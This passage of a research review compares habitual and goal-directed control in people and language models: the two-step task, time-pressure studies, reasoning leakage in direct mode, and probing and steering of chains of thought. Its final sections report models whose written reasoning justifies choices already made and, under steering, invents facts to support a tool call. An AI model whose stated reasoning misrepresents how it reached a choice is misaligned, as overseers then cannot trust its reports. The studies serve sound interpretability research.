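Planning hardly helps in the original task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-free learner won a reward on 55.8% of trials and the best planner on 55.7%. A player choosing at random at both stages would win on 50%. Learning which options to choose at the second stage accounted for nearly all the improvement over random choice, and both learners learn this the same way.

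Kool and colleagues checked whether this depended on the settings of the simulated players. They varied w from 0 to 1 across a wide range of learning rates and values of β, and repeated the process with 1,000 sets of drifting rewards. The relation between w and earnings stayed close to zero throughout. They traced this to five features of the task:

- the options' chances of paying are too similar;
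- those chances change too slowly for quick adjustment to matter;
- a good first choice leads to the wrong second stage 30% of the time;
- the choice at the second stage makes the first choice less important;
- a single win or loss reveals little about an option's chance of paying.

Correcting one of these features had little effect on the relation between planning and earnings, but correcting all five made it about 230 times stronger. Kool, Cushman and Gershman report in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that people who planned more on the original task did not earn more either.

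A low w does not show that someone is unable to plan, since planning takes effort and barely increases the reward in this task. A high score is equally uninformative about planning, which matters for tests of AI systems because they often report only a score. The experimenter has to look at which choices the system repeats after rare trips, or use a version of the task in which planning earns clearly more reward.

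### Planners with the wrong idea of the task

All these analyses assume that a planner knows how the task works. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an essay for general readers, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall that they came to doubt this after running an experiment. Rewards had made some people less likely to repeat a choice in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, and replaced the abstract instructions with a story.

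*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) compared two such stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, with earlier experiments. The stories gave a reason for the rare trips, but the chances of each trip and reward were the same as in the original task.

| Experiment | People | Median w | Middle half of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
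| Original task, repeated by Kool and colleagues | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 45 across both stories | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 45 across both stories | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

Kool and colleagues had also used a space story, so a story alone is not enough to raise the weight. The explanation of the rare trips may have raised it.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated pure planners with mistaken beliefs. One kind learned quickly from common trips, with a learning rate of 0.8, but slowly from rare ones, with a rate of 0.2. A reward therefore made it much more likely to repeat its choice after a common trip, but only slightly less likely to do so after a rare one. On average, reward increased repetition, which is the supposed sign of model-free learning. Another kind believed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed.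 The standard analysis classified both kinds as mixtures of planning and model-free learning, although neither used any model-free learning.

Some of the remaining effect of reward in the spaceship experiment also looked like a planner's mistake. Different displays could present the same first choice. A model-free learner should credit only the display it has just seen, but people responded to reward similarly across displays.

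*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) concludes that people given detailed instructions make mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. It also reports that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found that people given no instructions about the task's structure began with mostly model-free choices, and that explaining the structure strongly increased their model-based control.

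However, when 59 students in a Madrid replication were given the magic carpet story, their choices again showed a mixture of model-based and model-free control. They were significantly less model-based than those in the earlier magic carpet experiment, and excluding students who had failed questions about the instructions made no meaningful difference. Another 59 students saw each option in a fixed position, so the same choice always needed the same key. Reward had a somewhat stronger effect on their choices, as expected if links between pictures and movements contributed to that effect, but their fitted weights were almost the same as the first group's.

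Instructions affect how much people seem to plan, but the Madrid results make it unlikely that misunderstanding explains every sign of model-free learning. A difference in w between two groups, such as children and adults, could still arise because one group understood the task better.

### Why a fitted weight does not count mechanisms

The equation for w assumes that two sets of values exist, so fitting it produces a number even if the person followed four fixed rules or planned with a mistaken idea of the task. A weight of 0.39 therefore cannot be evidence that 39% of a person's control comes from one mechanism and 61% from another.

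Even if both sets of values exist, w does not show how they combine. In the worked example, a player who blends the two values on every trial with w = 0.5 takes each ship half the time. Another player might switch between controllers, using only planning on half of such trials and only model-free values on the rest. With β at 5.19, this player takes ship A 74% of the time when planning and 26% of the time otherwise, which also averages 50%. A single network that calculated the weighted average directly would also take each ship half the time.

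The estimate is also imprecise, even when the equation is correct. Kool and colleagues simulated 200 players of their improved task and estimated each player's weight from its choices. The correlation between the true and estimated weights was 0.68.

Models without this division can fit people's choices better. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the magic carpet data from 23 of the 24 participants, using models based on active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. As a family, these models described about 90% of the participants better than a model that mixed model-free and model-based values. The active inference models still included a tendency to repeat the first choice, which the researchers call a habit, but no cached values. They predicted how long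 people took to make the second choice but not the first.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, automated the search for alternative models. Like Kasenberg and colleagues, they had a language model write candidate programs. They used the choices of 548 people, a fifth of whom they held out for testing. They scored each program by its errors plus a penalty for every adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. A simple model-free model scored 257.9, and a simple mixture of model-free learning and planning scored 255.2. The discovered programs averaged about 221, whether the search started from the model-free model or the mixture. Adding planning thus improved the score by less than 3 points, and the search improved it by about another 34. The comparison used simplified versions of the standard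 models, so part of the gap may come from features that only the fuller versions include.

Despite these problems, w is still useful. If it changes after participants receive new instructions or a drug, their behaviour has changed, which supports behavioural separation but not the two stronger claims.

### Language models as players

A language model can play the task in text. The experimenter describes the ships and planets, adds the result of each trial to the input and asks for the next choice. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and reported in 2023 that its choices showed signs of model-based learning. CogBench, a 2024 collection of seven psychology experiments run on 35 language models, also included the task. In those tests, models made more model-based choices when the prompt asked them to consider the general problem before choosing.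 The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The signs mean something different in a language model than in a person. A person who shows the model-free pattern may have updated a stored value after each reward. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during the game, and the record of earlier trials is in its input text. If its choices look model-free, it must have computed that preference from the record, just as it would have to compute a plan. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, can also show the planner's pattern after purely model-free training.

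As with devaluation, a language model may have read about the task and the pattern that indicates planning. In thinking mode, a current model can write out the sums in the worked example within a few lines, so a high w would be unsurprising. Direct mode is more informative because the model has to combine the links and the rewards without writing any steps, though it could still follow the four fixed rules. To guard against these problems, an experimenter could invent a new story, swap the links partway through without announcing it, and compare the two modes on the same record of trials. After the swap, a model that used the fixed rules would keep making the old choices, while one that planned from the recorded trips would change them once the record contained enough evidence of the new links.

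### Centaur and what its fit shows

Other researchers use language models to predict what people will do. *Centaur* (2024) presents a model trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Its developers started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small number of additional weights to predict each participant's next choice. The experiments include the two-step task, and the developers also tested Centaur on a version with a different story. They see the model as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition, partly because its internal activity matched human brain activity more closely after training.

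Predicting people's choices well on this task does not show that Centaur has two controllers. If those choices look 39% model-based, a model trained to predict them has to reproduce that mixture, whatever mechanism it uses.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this objection. They describe the "ascription fallacy" of concluding that an AI system works the same way as people because it produces the same output. To avoid this mistake, their LAPITHS framework assesses how closely a system's structure follows what is known about human cognition and how general the system is, as well as how well its performance matches people's.

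Da Pelo and colleagues chose the two-step task as their main test because Centaur's developers had used it to support claims about both behaviour and the brain. They tested other recent language models that had no special training on the task, using a retrieval system to add information about its structure to the models' input. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without such training also matched human brain activity to a high degree.

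In a separate test, researchers removed crucial information about the tasks from Centaur's input, and it still generally predicted people's choices better than conventional cognitive models did. Much of its success must therefore come from something other than understanding the instructions, such as regularities in the sequence of choices. This is a serious limitation for a model of the two-step task, because explaining the task better can double the weight fitted to people's choices.

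The critique undermines the inference from a close fit to a human-like mechanism, but it does not show that Centaur lacks one, because nobody has established how the comparison models make their predictions either. The models' internal activity may still be a useful source of hypotheses. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of strategies inside language models that were simulating people's decisions. They used their findings to revise classical models of human choice, and the revised models fitted new behaviour better. Testing whether people use those strategies requires experiments on people.

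## Limiting the time or the reasoning a system may use

A person can have a habit that never shows, because a slower deliberative process corrects it before they act. This could explain why de Wit and colleagues failed five times to make people more habitual through practice. If it does, taking away the time or working memory that deliberation needs should expose the habit. Since hurry makes almost any process less accurate, the test has to show that people under pressure make the practised response more often than other wrong responses, not just more mistakes overall.

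### Habits that appear only in early responses

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Everyone took part in two conditions, with different symbols in each. In one, they practised for four days and made 4,000 responses, and in the other, they practised only until they reliably pressed the right keys.

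The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, participants needed about 44 trials to learn the new rule after four days of practice and about 40 after minimal practice, a difference that was not significant. From this result alone, one would conclude that four days of practice had not produced a habit.

Next, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone, which set how long they had to prepare. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key for a swapped symbol, well above the 25% expected by chance. With more time, they usually pressed the new key. After minimal practice, there was no such peak in old-key presses. In the first 300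 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, old-key presses were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, they were 7 points more common.

Hardwick and colleagues explain this by separating the preparation of a response from its execution. In their model, the old response becomes ready first, the new response later replaces it, and the person makes whichever is ready when the tone sounds. Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds and the new one after 500. A person who must respond at 300 milliseconds guesses. At 400 milliseconds they press the old key, and at 600 they press the new one. After four days of practice, this model fitted 17 of the 22 participants better than a model without a habit did. After minimal practice, the model without a habit fitted 21 of the 22 better.

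Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made 20,000 responses. They pressed the old key in the early period 10 percentage points more often than people with four days of practice. The model could predict this increase from speed alone, without assuming a stronger habit. Longer practice made the old response ready sooner, which left more time for it to appear before the new one replaced it. These participants also made more old-key errors while learning the new rule without a time limit, probably because they kept responding at the fast pace they had practised.

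### The same deadline after an outcome loses its worth

In that experiment, the correct response changed but no outcome lost value, so it was not a devaluation test. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same training and deadlines but different tests. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants helped a game character contact four organisations, each by either phone or bicycle. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces, which stood for meeting people, or a landscape, which stood for getting out into nature. In the tests, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

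Two of the organisations switched to the other method of contact for 28 people. When these participants had less than half a second to prepare, they chose correctly for 89% of the unchanged organisations and 64% of the changed ones. They used the old method 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds than when they had less than half a second. This matches the earlier result, although the experiment had no group with minimal practice.

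The other 29 people learned that the character was bored with one of the two outcomes, so they should stop contacting the organisations that led to it. Even with the least time, they withheld about 83% of these responses. But they also withheld about 22% of responses for the outcome that had kept its worth, so hurry may have made them less likely to respond at all. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index:

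habit index = 1 − (P_valued − P_devalued)

P_valued is the proportion of trials on which the person responds for the outcome that kept its value, and P_devalued is the proportion for the devalued outcome. The index is 0 for someone who always responds for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one, and 1 for someone who responds equally often for both. The average fell only from 0.38 with the least time to 0.32 with the most. A similar index for the group with changed methods of contact fell from 0.50 to 0.10.

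One possible reason for the difference is that doing nothing is easier than quickly choosing another action. Participants in the devaluation group also forgot some of what they knew, as their accuracy in naming each organisation's outcome fell from 93% at the start of training to 79% at the end. The researchers reminded them before the test, but people who had remembered less still tended to adjust less. Some of their responses for the devalued outcome may therefore have come from mistaken beliefs about the outcomes, which more time would not correct.

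A habit can also slow a correct response instead of causing an error. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Luque and colleagues in which people took longer to respond correctly after a devaluation. The delay grew with training, but only when they were under time pressure.

A short deadline does not remove goal-directed control altogether either. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target's position on a screen. In some blocks, the positions followed a repeating sequence of 12, so participants practised the same series of key presses many times. Occasionally two targets appeared, and participants could choose between one with an 80% chance of a reward and one with a 20% chance.

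Participants relied on the sequence when its next key matched the better target and inhibited it when the key matched the worse one. A habit that took over whenever time was short should have affected both kinds of choice equally, so participants' goals influenced their use of the habit even within 600 milliseconds.

### Occupying working memory

In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto and colleagues (2013) limited working memory instead of time. They reasoned that model-based control needs mental resources that model-free control does not. When people did a demanding second task during the two-step task, their choices became more model-free, and the fitted weight w moved towards 0.

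Economides and colleagues found that practice can remove this effect. One group in their experiment had to remember pairs of numbers during some blocks on each of three days. By the third day, their w in these blocks had risen by 0.32. Their accuracy on the number task also rose, from 82% to 90%, so they had not simply begun to neglect the numbers.

The test's logic also predicts that the model-free controller takes over when planning becomes harder. The evidence for this is weaker than the change in w suggests. Economides and colleagues analysed how the previous three trials affected each choice and found that the second task reduced the influence of planning in beginners, but they detected no model-free influence during it. Because w is a proportion, it can fall when planning gets worse even if model-free learning contributes no more than before. The second task also made choices more random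 and less responsive to the latest reward, including in trained participants, so it disrupted more than planning.

### Why a fast response does not identify a mechanism

A person who always plans may plan less far ahead when hurried. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* tested this idea with a task that added a third step to the two-step design. In its model, a person plans a certain number of steps ahead and uses cached values beyond that point. A driver, for example, might work out the next two turns and then rely on a general sense of which junction is a good one to reach. Participants planned to intermediate depths, and they planned significantly fewer steps when they had less time to decide. Time pressure therefore reduced how much they planned, rather than switching them from one complete controller to another.

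A different single mechanism could explain the results of the experiment with swapped keys. Both the old rule and the new one link a symbol directly to a key. Participants had practised each old link about 1,000 times and each new one far less, so a single memory system that retrieves familiar links faster would also make the old response appear first. The task does not require people to produce the new response by thinking about its consequences. The results are good evidence for behavioural separation, since a specific old response appears at a predictable time and a specific new one replaces it, but they do not establish that the two responses come from different computations.

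### Turning off a language model's reasoning

Direct mode is a language model's closest equivalent to a deadline. It removes the space where the model would write down intermediate results, so it resembles a limit on working memory more than a limit on time. The comparison works only if the model stops writing out its reasoning. Models often keep writing it out, which researchers call reasoning leakage.

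*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an openly available model from Alibaba, on AIME24, a set of difficult problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest. In thinking mode, the model solved 63% of the problems and wrote about 11,400 tokens per answer. In direct mode, it solved 24% but still wrote about 4,060 tokens per answer, which is several pages of text. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, switching from thinking to direct mode reduced accuracy from 93% to 83% and length from about 4,380 tokens to 960.

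The longer answers can contain reasoning. On one geometry problem in direct mode, the model left its thinking section empty and worked through the problem in the answer itself. It wrote "Wait", noted that something was incorrect and finally gave 51, which was wrong. In thinking mode, it gave the correct answer, 113.

The researchers measured leakage by counting reflective words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". They found 184 across all the direct-mode answers to AIME24, compared with 12,184 in thinking mode. They also had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge answers from Qwen3 models of three sizes on three tests. It found reasoning in 92 to 100% of the direct-mode answers, so direct mode rarely removes the worked steps even though it removes most of the reflective words.

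The judge's figure needs careful interpretation because its definition of reasoning includes any worked steps in the visible answer, even a short textbook solution. In the geometry example, the prompt also asked the model to reason step by step. A model that does so in direct mode may be following that instruction at the expense of another.

Wang and colleagues compared these results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. It wrote about 1,730 tokens per answer on AIME24, used no reflective words and solved 7% of the problems. But this model is from an earlier generation and differs from Qwen3-8B in much of its training, so the comparison cannot show that combining two modes in one model caused the longer answers.

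### Three variants trained from one base

A controlled comparison avoids this problem. The researchers trained three variants of the same Qwen2.5-7B model on 80,000 examples each. The first variant's examples were all answers with extended reasoning, the second's were all direct answers, and the third's included five reasoning examples for every four direct ones. The table gives each variant's accuracy, average answer length in tokens and total number of reflective words across the test.

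| Variant | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 87%; 4,341 tokens; 99,149 words | 33%; 12,325 tokens; 14,460 words |
| Mixture, thinking mode | 86%; 4,539 tokens; 105,655 words | 29%; 12,615 tokens; 15,217 words |
| Mixture, direct mode | 77%; 2,971 tokens; 64,622 words | 5%; 854 tokens; 1 word |
| Direct examples only | 53%; 430 tokens; 0 words | 2%; 583 tokens; 0 words |

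Leakage was large on MATH500, where the mixed variant's direct answers were about seven times as long as those of the variant trained only on direct answers, and were correct far more often. On AIME24, the mixed variant's direct answers were only somewhat longer and contained a single reflective word in the entire test, so leakage was small. Leakage therefore does not simply increase with problem difficulty, and a researcher who used only one of these tests could misjudge how well the modes separate.

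The higher accuracy on MATH500 suggests that the leaked reasoning helps, but a separate test is needed to show whether written reasoning actually produces the answer. Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce the leakage. They found that direct answers became shorter when training used more examples, a larger share of direct answers, or different questions for the two modes. Training the model to reason first and introducing direct answers later also helped. They suspect that long reasoning examples otherwise dominate training and interfere with learning to answer briefly, but they did not test this explanation separately.

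Their final recipe used 140,000 examples and taught reasoning first. On MATH500, it shortened the average direct answer from 1,086 tokens to 586 and cut the number of reflective words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, reflective words fell from 24,653 to 4,017, but accuracy also fell from 81% to 61%. So a high score in direct mode can depend on reasoning that this mode was supposed to remove.

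### Separate layers for each mode

The same group then changed the network itself. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that leakage persists partly because both modes use the same weights. In each layer of a typical language model, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert gives every layer two feed-forward networks, one for each mode, and the modes share everything else, including attention. The user's choice of mode determines which set of feed-forward networks the model uses for the whole answer. In training, each example updates only the shared parts and the feed-forward networks for its own mode.

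The main test started from a version of Qwen3-4B. For comparison, the researchers retrained the same model with their earlier recipe and ordinary, fully shared layers. The results on AIME24 were:

| Measure | Shared layers | Path-Lock Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective words per direct answer | 6.01 | 0.35 |
| Tokens per direct answer | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| Accuracy in direct mode | 35% | 45% |
| Accuracy in thinking mode | 60% | 61% |

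Whether Path-Lock Expert reduces the number of reflective words depends on the baseline. Alibaba's released two-mode version of Qwen3-4B used 0.17 reflective words per direct answer, fewer than Path-Lock Expert, but it wrote 12,506 tokens on average and solved 23% of the problems. A model can evidently write at length while rarely using the words on the list. Even Path-Lock Expert's 4,101 tokens are far from an immediate answer.

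With Qwen2.5-7B, separate layers raised direct-mode accuracy on AIME24 from 3% to 26%, but this comparison is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that they trained both models on the same data. Yet the baseline's accuracy and answer length on MATH500 match, to two decimal places, results in their 2025 paper, which used a different dataset. Better training data may therefore account for some of the gain.

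Some leakage also remained, and the amount depended on the starting model. Direct answers on AIME24 contained 0.02 reflective words with Qwen2.5-7B, which had no thinking mode, and 0.39 with the two-mode Qwen3-4B. The researchers suspect that the shared attention retains patterns from earlier training in reasoning.

Path-Lock Expert partly separates direct mode from thinking mode in its structure. An engineer can change or remove one mode's feed-forward networks without affecting the other mode, but a change to the shared attention can affect both. Since the researchers built this division in, it is not evidence that an ordinary language model has separate parts for the two modes.

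It does not establish algorithmic separation either. The two sets of feed-forward networks begin as identical copies, like the two calculators that perform the same computation. Training makes them different, but the experiments measure what each mode writes and how often it is right, so they don't show whether the two sets compute their answers in different ways.

### Answers with no written reasoning

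A stricter test makes the model give its answer immediately, with no room for worked steps. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared immediate answers with answers after a chain of thought in 15 models. They attribute accuracy on immediate answers to knowledge retrieval, and the change in accuracy after a chain of thought to reasoning adjustment. This change has two parts:

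change = wrong answers corrected − right answers lost

On MMLU, GLM 9B got 63.8% of questions right when it answered immediately. With a chain of thought, it corrected its answers to 14.5% of all questions but spoiled 8.2%, for a net gain of 6.3 points. The much smaller Qwen 1.5B corrected 13.8% and spoiled 17.7%, so reasoning lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points. Larger models gained more, mainly because they spoiled fewer correct answers. The smallest Llama model spoiled 53% of its initially correct answers and the largest spoiled 7%, while the share of wrong answers they corrected rose only from 29% to 38%.

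The effect also depended on the subject. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when a model needs to work something out from knowledge it already has, but cannot supply a missing fact.

These figures measure the effect of writing out reasoning, but the split into retrieval and adjustment depends on further assumptions. A model that answers immediately still uses every layer of its network, and those layers may carry out several steps of a calculation, so a correct answer need not come from memory. The method also assumes that a model with a chain of thought starts from the same quick answer and then revises it. A model that answered twice with some randomness would also correct some answers and spoil others, although it would show no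 net gain on average.

The paper also reports that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. This finding would be relevant to structural separation, but it depends on the same definitions of knowledge and reasoning.

When answering immediately, the 15 models got 35 to 81% of the MMLU questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The largest Llama model scored 81.1% immediately and 82.4% with a chain of thought, so it could do nearly as well on this exam without writing out its reasoning. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how much current models can work out without writing.

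A fall in accuracy is also less informative than the old-key errors in the experiment with swapped keys, because it does not show what replaced the correct answer. An experimenter could adapt the bat-and-ball puzzle to find out. If the two items still cost $1.10 together but the bat costs 90 cents more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that repeats the well-known solution to the original puzzle will give 5 cents, and one that subtracts 90 cents from $1.10 will give 20. If immediate answers cluster at 5 cents and answers after reasoning at 10, a familiar response has appeared in place of the correct one. If the immediate errors are scattered, the limit has probably just made the calculation less reliable.

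## Checking whether written reasoning makes the choice

A chain of thought that looks like deliberation, with considerations listed and compared before a choice, may only justify a choice the network had already computed from the prompt alone. Thinking mode would then choose the same way as direct mode and add an explanation. Matching answers in the two modes would not settle the question, since the model could reach the same answer by reasoning in one mode and without reasoning in the other. Researchers therefore examine the network after it has processed the prompt and before it starts writing its reasoning.

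### Probes and steering

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, and researchers call these numbers the layer's activity. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from this activity, in this case the model's eventual choice. To build one, researchers give the model many questions and record the activity just before the first word of its reasoning, along with what it eventually chose. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest.

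The usual score is AUROC, also called AUC. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random case of one choice above a random case of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe can predict a choice from activity that has no influence on it. Steering tests for influence by changing the activity while the model runs:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

h′ = h + α × v

Here μ₁ is the average activity in cases where the model later made one choice, such as "yes", and μ₀ is the average where it made the other. The researchers multiply the difference v by α, which sets the strength and direction of the push, and add the result to the current activity h. Unlike ablation, steering leaves every component working. If steering along v changes the choice more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the activity along v can influence the choice.

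### Choosing whether to use a tool

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to two small reasoning models. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Its score dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and rose close to 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

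The researchers then steered each model towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new examples for each direction. The table gives the share of choices that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model and test | Steered away from a tool | Steered towards a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

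The paper gives the range as 7 to 79%. Pushes of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no choices.

When steering flipped a decision, the reasoning often justified the new one. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it could not play the song. With steering, its reasoning included the same mismatch but ended with the conclusion that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models classify how steering changed the reasoning. The two classifications agreed for 58 of the cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, the reasoning relied on invented facts or intentions, and in the other 5 it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering stopped a tool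 call on When2Call, the most common change was longer, more hesitant reasoning.

These results do not show that the activity before reasoning fixed the choice, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, which could have biased every sentence of the reasoning as well as the starting point. Steering also flipped more of Qwen3-4B's choices in thinking mode than in direct mode. On When2Call, for example, it added a tool call in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without. If the reasoning had no effect on the choice, the two rates should have been similar. The difference suggests that the reasoning passed the bias on to the choice.

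### Answers to yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call an answer "pre-committed" if a model determines it before writing its reasoning. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. These models can follow instructions, but their developers had not trained them specifically to reason at length.

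| Question | Probe score before reasoning, across models | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

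The probe did worst on the logic questions, where reasoning helped most. We would expect this if the models worked out many of those answers while writing and had the others ready beforehand.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning behind correct answers. Replacing it with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed 52 to 78% of the answers about anachronisms. The models rarely needed the reasoning to answer these questions, but it could still change the answer they would otherwise have given.

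Steering flipped answers more often than random pushes of the same size, especially in the larger models. Sometimes the steered reasoning contained a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion contradicted them. One model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. But in a sample of 200 steered answers, the judge model found both faults in 108, only a false premise in 47 and only a faulty conclusion in 40. Much of the steering therefore seems to have damaged the reasoning in general, rather than producing a coherent case for a new answer.

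The results were different for GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Its probe scores were much lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models decide more within the chain of thought. But the task also matters, because Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict the same model's tool choices before it began to reason.

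### A choice that appears at the end of the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Their probe could hardly predict this choice in advance. To measure how well the conversation's text predicted the choice, they trained a second classifier on the text alone, without access to the model's activity.

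| Point at which the probe read the activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifier, for comparison | 0.631 |
| Before reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of reasoning | 0.976 |

For three quarters of the reasoning, the probe did about as well as the classifier that saw only the words. The researchers also trained a version of the model to decide immediately. At the end of the prompt, the probe predicted this version's choice with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words-only classifier. The method can therefore detect an early choice when there is one.

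Before reasoning, the model's activity did contain information about the situation. A probe that chose among five kinds of help the conversation might need, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, had a balanced accuracy of 0.51, where chance is 0.20. By the end of the reasoning, this had fallen to 0.34. The model seems to have represented the kind of situation first and turned this into a choice later.

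Its behaviour also changed with reasoning. In direct mode, the original model spoke in 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% in thinking mode. To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of decisions. Replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Keeping half of the real reasoning therefore preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a modest effect of content. Without the filler comparison, cutting the reasoning short would have made the decisions seem more dependent on its content than they were.

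The high score at the end is less informative than the flat scores before it, because the model may have written its conclusion by then and the probe may only be detecting that text in the model's activity. The analysis also used only 196 cases, each a three-line extract. With full conversations, the probe detected a modest early signal beyond what could be predicted from the words alone, although the choice was still much easier to decode after reasoning.

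### Why a readable leaning is not yet a decision

A probe can predict a model's choice before the model has made it, by detecting a feature of the prompt that will later determine the choice. In the tool tests, that feature is often the list of tools, because a model with no music player cannot play a song. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not compare their probe with a text-only classifier, so the probe's high scores may partly reflect such features. In the conversation task, early probe scores fell close to the text-only level when Mendi and Bent compared only cases of the same kind.

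In a related result, Cox and colleagues found that the words most closely associated with their own probe directions included general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. They argue that it is reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer when it is enough to determine the answer. But a model that represents an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible may still have to use that information to choose between yes and no.

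Even when a model really does lean toward one choice, that leaning can change before it answers. The early and later probes disagreed on up to a fifth of the tool choices, and mistaken reasoning overturned many answers about anachronisms.

A low early score can also mislead. On the logic questions, the probe for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored only 0.69, but the model kept all 50 of the answers tested when dots replaced its reasoning. It could apparently compute them without written steps at the moment of answering, after the point where the probe was applied.

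A probe placed partway through the reasoning may also pick up a candidate the model is about to mention instead of its final answer. For example, a model about to write "it could be B" may carry B in its activity even if it will eventually answer D. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates these signals by fitting one probe to the candidate the model names next and another to its final answer. At the end of the prompt, the final-answer probe was correct 17.8% of the time, against 18.0% expected by chance. This analysis covers only responses that reached the correct answer after first mentioning a wrong one, so it may leave out questions on which the model had an answer from the start.

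Researchers can also test when a model settles on an answer without using a probe, by interrupting its reasoning and asking for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) did this with two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school mathematics problems, and found that the models had not settled on their answers early. When given a completed chain of thought, however, the models relied mainly on the answer stated in it and did not retrace the steps. An experimenter who changes the steps but leaves the stated answer in place could therefore wrongly conclude that reasoning never matters.

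### How training can separate the text from the choice

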